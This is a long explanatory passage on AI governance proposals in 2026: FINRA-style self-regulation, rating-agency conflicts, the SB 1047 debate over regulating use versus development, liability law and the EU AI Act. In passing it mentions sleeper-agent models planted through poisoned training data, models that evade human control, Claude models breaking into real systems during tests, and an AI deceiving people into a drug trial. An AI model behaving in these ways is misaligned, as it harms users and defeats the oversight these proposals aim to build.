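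FINRA's examiners regularly visit firms and check their records, for example to see whether a broker sold risky investments to a pensioner who needed safe ones. FINRA also uses software to search the orders and trades that firms must report in a standard format. The software can detect, for example, a trader who places a large order to move the price, then cancels it before anyone can accept it.

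If FINRA's staff and a firm cannot agree on a penalty, the case usually goes to a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. In 2021 it imposed what was then its largest penalty, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and making it pay customers about $12.6 million. Robinhood's violations included misleading customers and system failures that stopped them from trading.

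FINRA mainly enforces written rules on how firms trade and treat customers, whereas a bank supervisor judges whether the whole firm is sound. FINRA also checks that brokers have enough capital, and it publishes its penalties.

Self-regulation of brokers has had serious failures. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

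FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Its chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*). In November, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry governors hold the majority. If the SEC agrees, FINRA will have given up the public majority that the AI proposals copy.

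FINRA has also missed dangers at the edge of its authority. In 2009, a committee of its board found that FINRA had received warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford's brokerage. Staff doubted that the certificates, which came from an offshore bank, counted as securities under FINRA's rules. The certificates were part of a fraud of about $7 billion.

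### Three plans from the summer of 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, funded mostly by industry. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, for signs of deception and for attempts to get past safeguards. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

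The body would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, but a developer that knew the benchmarks could try to keep a model's scores just below the cutoff. Hassabis thinks companies would want the title of "Frontier Lab" for its prestige. That is more plausible while the duties remain voluntary.

Thirty days is also long compared with the time between model releases. If every Google DeepMind release that autumn had needed a full review, the body would have been testing two or three of the company's models at any time.

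Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough. FINRA has no comparable role, and competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking antitrust law.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and AI companies would help set its standards, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the story. The plan's supporters hoped to treat developers more predictably after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Hassabis's proposal had won praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

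The most detailed design comes from Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April. His *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), published by Lawfare, describes a private body whose examiners would audit developers from selecting training data to monitoring after release. The body would impose lighter penalties itself, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring. A government supervisor would handle large fines and orders to suspend a model.

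| | Hassabis | White House plan, as reported | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above a benchmark threshold | Unclear | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP |
| Government supervisor | Federal government, agency unspecified | SEC | A new agency built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Unclear | Companies that supply computing power |
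| Who governs | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unclear | A board with a majority of independent members |
| Models used only inside the company | Not specified | Unclear | Must pass safety tests |

Thomas chose his compute threshold before Kaplan's figures for Claude showed how much it could miss. This weakness is limited because a single model above the threshold would make a company a member and bring its other models under the rules. Thomas also wants the government supervisor to control the threshold and eventually replace it with one based on what models can do.

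### What became of the White House plan

The administration had already rejected part of what Hassabis wanted before Bloomberg's report. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said it would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). A voluntary review is compatible with that promise, but a test that every frontier model must pass before deployment is effectively a licence.

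The plan was reportedly still under consideration on 3 September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) called it possibly the best available option. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026), it was the third time in three days that he had dismissed calls for AI safety rules.

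Trump did not mention Bessent's plan in that post, and it is unclear whether the White House has dropped it. Hassabis wanted a body operating by the end of the year, but Congress had not created one by early December. Thomas says mandatory membership would need a law. The president could start a voluntary version sooner under the Defense Production Act, which can protect cooperating companies from antitrust claims, but Trump's posts make that look unlikely.

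### Who paid for the ratings

Critics of an industry-funded AI regulator point to the credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but the agencies switched to charging the issuers, the companies that sold the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's grades were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's did the same.

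By the 2000s, a bank selling mortgage securities could choose whichever rating agency offered the better grade. Moody's gave its highest grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*. McIntosh (2026), in *Credit Ratings and the Unequal Costs of the 2008 Crisis*, attributes part of the crisis to issuers paying for their own ratings. Poor data and mistaken models of house prices also contributed to the bad grades.

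In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call the rating agencies the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluations. They say a designer must answer five questions: how to ensure independence, protect findings that matter to national security, win the trust of the public and allied governments, guarantee access to models and skilled staff, and measure safety.

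The comparison with rating agencies fits private evaluators better than a single regulator. A developer that disliked one evaluator's conclusions could hire another, as issuers did with rating agencies, but it could not switch regulators if the law required it to belong to a single body like FINRA. It could still withhold cooperation or threaten to cut funding. If FINRA's 3,200 firms all paid the same fee, each would provide about 0.03% of the budget. If five AI developers split a regulator's budget equally, each would provide 20%, and the regulator would find it much harder to ignore their objections.

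Graham Steele discusses self-regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation, but never all of it. He also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas's design partly meets Steele's demand for more than self-regulation, because a government supervisor could enforce the rules directly. Hassabis mentions federal oversight but says little about what the government could do if the self-regulatory body were too lenient.

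### Safeguards against capture

FINRA's defenders point first to the public majority on its board. Thomas would copy it and have independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. New independent members would need approval from a majority of the industry members and a majority of the existing independent ones. He argues that this would select people the industry respects. It would also let the industry block anyone it considered too strict, which weakens the safeguard considerably. Nguyen and colleagues add that even a public majority can gradually acquire conflicts of interest and lose sight of the public's priorities.

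These proposals would rely more on separating funding by purpose. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while institutions with a record of public service did the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit both money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. METR's access to Anthropic had no such protection.

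Thomas would instead collect a levy from companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would reduce each developer's influence over the budget, and a statutory minimum would stop the industry from underfunding the regulator. The payers and the companies under review would still overlap, since Google both sells computing power and develops models.

The best argument for putting the regulator outside the government is that it could pay enough to hire AI engineers. Thomas estimates that a good one costs about $1 million a year, so a technical staff of 100 would cost about $100 million. Congress could let an ordinary agency pay such salaries and charge developers for them, but he points out that Congress has never given one agency all the freedoms that self-regulatory organisations have. The staff would also work for the regulator rather than for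 a single developer, unlike the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

In Thomas's scheme, the government supervisor could ask the private body for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. But after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of almost any federal agency at will, so the supervisor could come under political pressure to weaken a rule or punish a company the president disliked. Thomas would therefore require the supervisor to give reasons, seek public comment and defend disputed decisions in court.

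Courts limit how far a private regulator can escape political control by restricting the power it can exercise without government approval. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI regulator on the same model might have to wait for government review before forcing a dangerous developer out of the market.

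### Independent standards and auditors

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis draws the opposite conclusion from *Slaughter*. Since any federal regulator would answer to the White House, he wants an independent board to write a standard for frontier developers, and auditors to check that each developer follows it. Developers already have many of the necessary internal procedures. Microsoft, for instance, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders have no agreed standard for checking these procedures.

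Gadinis's model is international accounting. The profession set up a standards committee in 1973, but the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it became more independent. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its full-time members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and received salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the oversight body, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

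This arrangement protects the standard-writers better than Thomas's does, because politicians have less power over what they write, but it does less to protect the auditors. American accounting standards already came from an independent board when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000 and approved accounts that concealed large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a separate body to inspect auditors under the SEC's oversight. AI auditors who depended on a few rich developers would probably need similar inspection, which would bring back some of the government control that Gadinis wants to avoid.

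### A handful of firms and no settled rules

FINRA enforces rules that most people in the industry accept and understand. For example, a broker who learns that a client is about to buy a large block of shares must not buy some first and profit when the price rises. Examiners can prove the offence from the times of the two purchases. They could not establish so clearly from a log of an AI model's answers that the model is dangerous, and Nguyen and colleagues say that no settled science of frontier assessment exists. They recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on one day, and treating early results as provisional. A new AI regulator would therefore spend its first years developing the kind of tests that FINRA's examiners already have.

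FINRA's large membership also helps it compare and discipline firms. It can expel a small broker without disrupting the stock market, but expelling one of five frontier developers would remove a fifth of them, and officials worried about competition with China would resist. With ten industry seats and only five members, every company could have two, so none would need competitors' support in elections. Thomas expects developers to favour strict enforcement against their rivals. That may happen where a rule burdens one company more than another, but the Nasdaq dealers kept their prices wide even though each could have won business by narrowing them. Gruver, who supports the FINRA model, wants strong legal protection against cartels for this reason.

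A bigger difference is that FINRA can publish the details of a broker's misconduct, whereas an AI examiner might discover something dangerous to publish, such as an unknown way to break into banks or make a pathogen. The AI body would also have early access to every developer's models, which would make it a major target for foreign spies. Thomas doubts that the SEC has the technical expertise or security arrangements for this work. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body publish general ratings, share detailed findings with the developer concerned and classify the most dangerous information. A small group with security clearances could use government intelligence to improve the tests but would not write them. Outsiders could scrutinize some results, but the public would still have to trust the body about the most important risks.

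Foreign governments might not accept an American industry body's judgement, and the public might not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. That could make the ratings more useful abroad, but foreign members might not be able to see the classified evidence behind them.

Gruver expects businesses and consumers to avoid AI products that don't meet the regulator's standards, just as investors avoid brokers who don't belong to FINRA. This is doubtful for open-weight models, because people can run them without dealing with any company that the regulator could expel. Thomas would let cloud companies and other businesses offer these models only after the supervisor had tested and registered them. He thinks this would cover most commercial use but concedes it would not stop a determined individual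 from using a foreign model.

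## The case for regulating only the use of AI

Certification, supervision and an industry-funded regulator would all put duties on the companies that develop AI. Many engineers, investors and lawyers think the law should instead regulate only how people use AI. Their arguments became prominent in 2024, when California nearly adopted the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

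### SB 1047 and its veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it by large majorities that August. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

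Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

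Under the bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing official approval, and sent the attorney general a signed statement within 30 days after release. This is closer to how American carmakers certify their cars than to how the FAA certifies aircraft. If a violation injured someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a later violation, in addition to any damages.

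Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB-1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) listed startups, open-source organisations and several prominent AI researchers among the other critics. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said applying such safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry seemed like overkill. But a model that cost more than $100 million to train could almost certainly do much more than write poems. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the bill, arguing that other industries already accept this kind of liability, "from cars to airplanes to medicine".

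Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

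These reasons suggest different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, a law should cover more developers, but if danger depends on the setting, it should focus on certain uses. Newsom was still open to regulating developers. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a narrower law that requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

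### Motors, hammers and people

Other critics did reject regulating the technology itself. In Time, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, because safety depends much more on the application than on the technology. A law that made the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb would demand the impossible, because the manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with its motor.

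In a statement to the US Senate, Ng argued that people can work out what they want from a particular application. For example, they want medical devices to be safe and underwriting software not to discriminate. This is a good response to the problem that there is no agreed measure of safety for general-purpose AI. A regulator may know how often a heart monitor can be allowed to miss an emergency without knowing how safe a general-purpose model should be.

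But governments do regulate motors themselves for properties that matter in any use. The United States sets minimum efficiency standards for many electric motors, and the FAA issues type certificates for aircraft engines as well as for whole aircraft. A model's tendency to deceive people would be such a property, because a bank, a hospital and a school could all use the same model. A model can also contribute more to a weapon than a motor can. A motor supplies only motion, so a bomb-maker has to know how to build the rest, whereas a capable model might supply some of that knowledge.

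The investment firm a16z compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices already apply to people who use AI, and rules about training models would not change whether a fraudster goes to prison. a16z would rather train prosecutors to build cases involving AI and help government agencies share what they learn. It would accept new laws that respond to proven risks if their benefits exceed their costs, including any harm to competition. a16z has a financial interest in the outcome because it invests in AI startups, which have fewer lawyers than their larger rivals.

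Regulating only the use of hammers is easy to justify because one attacker with a hammer can hurt only a few people. Governments treat explosives differently. The United States, for example, requires manufacturers, dealers and users of dynamite to have licences or permits. Whether AI is more like a hammer or dynamite depends on how much damage one person can do with it, which is disputed.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI systems to people. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) wrote that everyone is capable of crime, but "we don't imprison everyone as a precaution". The law punishes what people do, and he thinks it should treat AI the same way. To certify a model in advance, officials would have to anticipate every task, setting and tool, including tools invented after they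 tested it.

His proposal leaves more room for regulating developers than this suggests. He accepts testing and certification as a baseline for AI, just as doctors and drivers must qualify before they practise or drive. He mainly wants continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in real use, with legal protection for companies that report incidents honestly and fix them quickly. Developers hold much of the information needed for such assessments. He also wants acts that are illegal for people to remain illegal when they are carried out or "enabled" by AI, which could make a developer responsible for a crime its model assisted.

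The comparison between AI models and people fails on deterrence. The threat of prison discourages many people from crime, but nobody can imprison a model, so any punishment has to fall on a person or company. A model's developer can also copy it thousands of times in an afternoon, and every copy has the same faults.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, without relying on an analogy, that most questions about misuse have no answer until someone specifies how and where a person is using the model.

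Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline at work. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are better defences because they can examine the link.

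Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Much of the help an attacker needs is with general laboratory work, so a model that could never assist an attacker would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They allow some exceptions. For example, sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, and a developer can train its model to refuse to make them. They also accept that their argument is weaker for accidents and biased answers than for misuse.

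The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a general rule favouring either is unhelpful. The safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers assess "downstream" safety for a known setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, while "upstream" safety concerns dangers that do not belong to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies very well to phishing but poorly to a model that evades control.

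Claude models broke into real systems during some tests. Better isolation would have prevented this, and a more cautious model might have too, so both levels matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed a broader position. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that they expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to rely on many defences, not only on training models to behave well. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these.

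In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers profit from beneficial uses of AI and so have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of harmful ones. They proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. It is easier to identify a criminal from hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives.

### Recalling an open-weight model

Open-weight models are the hardest case for people who want to regulate developers, because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. AEI compares the developer to an artist whose work others adapt. If the law held artists liable for every offensive adaptation, few would publish anything. AEI argued that laws such as SB 1047 would prevent developers from ever giving up control of a model, because they might have to shut it down.

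The bill's final text did not go that far. A "full shutdown" covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a developer could have published a model's weights without being required to recall every download. A company that spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning someone else's model would have become the developer of a new one. But the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that unmodified copies did not cause critical harms, and its tests would have had to consider what could happen if someone removed the safeguards. A cautious company might have decided not to publish a very capable model. Ng thinks such laws would make AI less safe, because academic researchers use open models to find problems and test solutions.

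A recall is still a reasonable remedy for accidents, but a poor one for deliberate misuse. The developer could stop distributing the faulty version, publish a corrected one and warn the public. A business whose customer-service chatbot gave dangerous medical advice would probably install the correction, just as most companies install security updates, but a criminal would keep the old version. The government could also order websites to remove the old version and cloud companies to stop running it, but that would not affect someone with suitable computers at home or a server abroad.

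The danger also depends on how much an open model adds to what criminals can already do, which Narayanan and Kapoor call its marginal risk. In 2024 they cited research that found that automated searches for software flaws posed little marginal risk. That finding is now out of date for the best open models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro exploited 81% of the flaws in Moonshot's test.

Open models are also close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

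| Model on 3 December 2026 | Score | First closed model at that level | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

The gap for Kimi was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimated the gap at about 4.4 months. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap to the frontier could be larger.

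If the law required only closed developers to install safeguards against a dangerous ability, someone who waited three to six months could probably download a model of similar overall strength without effective safeguards, though a particular skill may take more or less time to spread. The delay would still be useful if software companies used it to find and fix the flaws that such models can exploit. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have applied to Moonshot, whose model ranks highest among the open-weight models in the table.

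Open models make use-based regulation harder to enforce, even though its supporters often treat these models as proof that rules for developers are futile. The police have to find each offender, and the developer has no logs that could help them.

### Faults and offenders that use-based law cannot reach

A rule for users works only if they can notice the danger and act on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a particular event triggers harmful behaviour. Someone may have planted malicious text in the training data to cause this, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. An accounting firm that bought access to such a model could test it on hundreds of old invoices and find nothing wrong. A law requiring the firm to use AI carefully would not help, because the firm would already have been careful. The law would also be regulating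 the victim if the model defrauded the firm.

Legislators also have to predict which uses will be dangerous. They can manage this for software that only assesses loan applications, but general-purpose models may lead to scientific, commercial and military activities that do not exist yet.

a16z's answer is to enforce laws that already forbid the harm, whatever tool someone uses. These laws work best when the police can identify the offender and a court can punish him. An anonymous hacker in a country that does not extradite suspects may have little to fear from either. Lawsuits face a similar limit. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that courts may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with no substantial assets in the victim's country, as already happens with many cyber harms.

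Punishment, even when it is certain, comes too late for the victims of a catastrophe, and it may not deter an attacker who expects to die. Weil shares Ramakrishnan's worry about harms that no developer could pay for. He would let courts award punitive damages after a "near miss", a smaller accident that could easily have become a disaster. For example, if an AI system deceived people into joining a drug trial and some of them fell ill, the court could make the system's developer pay for the larger risk that the deception revealed.

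Damages for near misses would cover the full risk of a disaster only if near misses were much more common than disasters. Suppose the most a company and its insurers could pay is $10 billion, and a disaster would kill a million people. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of about $13 million per death, the loss would be $13 trillion, or 1,300 times as much. Damages could match the full risk only if there were at least 1,300 near misses for every disaster. With only ten, they would cover less than 1% of it. Weil says that if such warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need an approval system like the FDA's as a backstop.

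### A job advertisement in Texas

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the common assumption that regulating uses of AI burdens companies less than regulating models. Their example is Texas HB 1709, a bill meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed laws with the same basic framework.

Suppose a small firm advertises a job on social media, and the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. HB 1709 defined a "decision" as anything with a material effect on access to an opportunity such as employment, which could include the algorithm's choice because it affects who can apply. The firm would then have to write a risk management plan and an algorithmic impact assessment for its use of social media. It might have to do the same if it asked a chatbot to help write the job description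 and the result differed meaningfully from what the firm would have written alone. To avoid these requirements, the firm would have to persuade a judge that the legislature could not have intended the bill to be read literally.

The firm would also have to explain a system it did not build, and even AI researchers might struggle to answer some of the questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to give up using AI and others to let only senior managers decide how staff may use it. They think this would slow the small, local experiments through which people usually discover what a new technology is good for.

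Such a law can cost a lot because it applies to so many organisations. If 100,000 companies each spent $5,000 a year on these documents, the total would be $500 million. By comparison, ten frontier developers that each spent $20 million complying with safety rules would spend $200 million in total.

The example is flawed because Ball and Ramakrishnan also say that the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses. It would better fit a company just above that limit. Covering job advertisements is not absurd either, since an algorithm that shows them mostly to men could do real damage. In 2022 Meta settled a federal lawsuit alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. But that case supports a duty on the company that runs the algorithm, because advertisers could not correct the system and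 Meta could.

HB 1709 also differs from a16z's proposal. The bill would have required paperwork before any harm occurred, whereas a16z mainly wants prosecutors to enforce existing law afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good argument against broad new duties for users, but their argument against a16z's approach is much weaker because that approach would place very little burden on an honest company.

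### The careful driver in a large car

Victims can already sue a developer for negligence, but Weil explains why such lawsuits often would not prevent reckless releases. He uses the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not normally whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether his trip was worth the risk to other people. Judges can compare his driving with a careful driver's, but they have no similar standard for whether he should have made the trip.

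Negligence law does not deter people from activities that do more harm than good even when done carefully. Suppose a trip is worth $3 to a driver and creates $5 of expected harm to others, however carefully he drives. Under negligence law, a careful driver pays nothing if he hits someone, so he makes the trip. Under strict liability, which makes a person pay for the harm whether or not he was careful, he would expect to pay $5 and would stay at home.

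A developer may be in the same position as that driver. Suppose a release would earn $100 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million. If the developer has carried out all the standard tests and training, a court will probably not find it negligent. Weil thinks this would be true even if the developer's engineers knew that the model's safeguards were unlikely to hold. The best available precautions may be inadequate, but the court would not usually ask whether the developer should have waited. Product liability goes a little further, because the crashworthiness doctrine lets courts examine a car's design, but they generally ask whether a safer design was possible, not whether anyone should have sold the car.

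Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. Courts usually reserve this rule for activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people take care. The rule would suit developers better than ordinary users, because few people develop frontier models and many use them. Weil agrees with the opponents of SB 1047 that officials know too little to write detailed safety rules, but he disagrees with many of them about who should pay for any harm.

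### Disputes over facts and over values

Few of these writers want only one kind of rule. They disagree mainly about which rules should do most of the work.

Research could reduce some of that disagreement, because some of it is about facts. Developers can measure how much useful ability a model loses when they remove a dangerous one. Investigators can find out how often criminals use AI, whether they prefer open models, and whether a safeguard stops them or only sends them to another model. Economists can study whether safety rules drive startups out of the market. Incident reports could show whether serious failures usually follow smaller ones, which would help determine how far Weil's punitive damages could work.

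Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the annual chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of something that has never happened, so legislators have to decide who should bear the burden of proof. a16z would place it on those who want a new law. People who give more weight to irreversible harm would require developers to show that their models are safe enough.

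People also disagree about how much responsibility a company should bear for crimes others commit with its product, and about how much risk is worth accepting so that anyone can study, alter and share a powerful model. Better tests could inform those choices, but legislators would still have to make them.

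## How the EU AI Act and American measures combine these models

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It was first drafted to regulate uses of AI, and legislators added a chapter on models during the negotiations. The United States has no comparable federal law. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risks, the White House has intervened in some model releases, and members of Congress have proposed three bills that borrow from the rules for different industries.

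### A product-safety law for AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU laws for products such as toys, machinery and lifts. Under those laws, a manufacturer decides what its product is for, checks it against a list of requirements, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. If the product follows an official European standard, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. An independent testing body must check some riskier products before they go on sale, but officials usually look at products only afterwards. This system is closer to the way American carmakers certify their own cars than to the approval that European countries require for each type of car.

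The Act applies the same method to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are parts of products that already need an independent check, such as many medical devices. Others serve purposes on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must state that purpose, identify the risks (including foreseeable misuse), examine its training data for bias, test the software's accuracy and design it so that a person can overrule it. The company can usually assess its own compliance. The employer's duties include following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee the software.

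All of this depends on the product having an intended purpose. The company can choose an accuracy test because it knows the software will rank applicants. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for models without such a purpose, and the gap became obvious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Legislators could have treated a general-purpose model as high-risk because somebody might use it to rank applicants, but its developer would have had to assess it for every purpose on the list. They could instead have exempted the developer because it intended none of those purposes. A small firm that built a hiring tool on the model would then have been responsible for a model it could not inspect.

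France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on general-purpose AI models in November 2023. Like Ng and a16z, they wanted the law to govern applications, with codes of conduct for developers. A month later, the negotiators settled on a separate chapter for these general-purpose models.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

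In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one firm will spread to others, as it did from Lehman Brothers to the money-market funds. The Act uses the term for dangers that come from the most advanced models' abilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build. The comparison works well for a hidden fault in a model that thousands of businesses rely on, but less well for a model that helps one person make a weapon, because that harm doesn't have to spread from company to company. The Act borrows little else from macroprudential regulation. Developers assess their own models one at a time, and none has to estimate how risks add up across the industry. However, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

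The Act presumes that a model has the most advanced abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results or its number of business users. This makes the EU's threshold less rigid than the one in SB 1047. The Commission could still overlook a very efficient model for a while, because a developer that stays below the threshold does not have to report how much computation it used.

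Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

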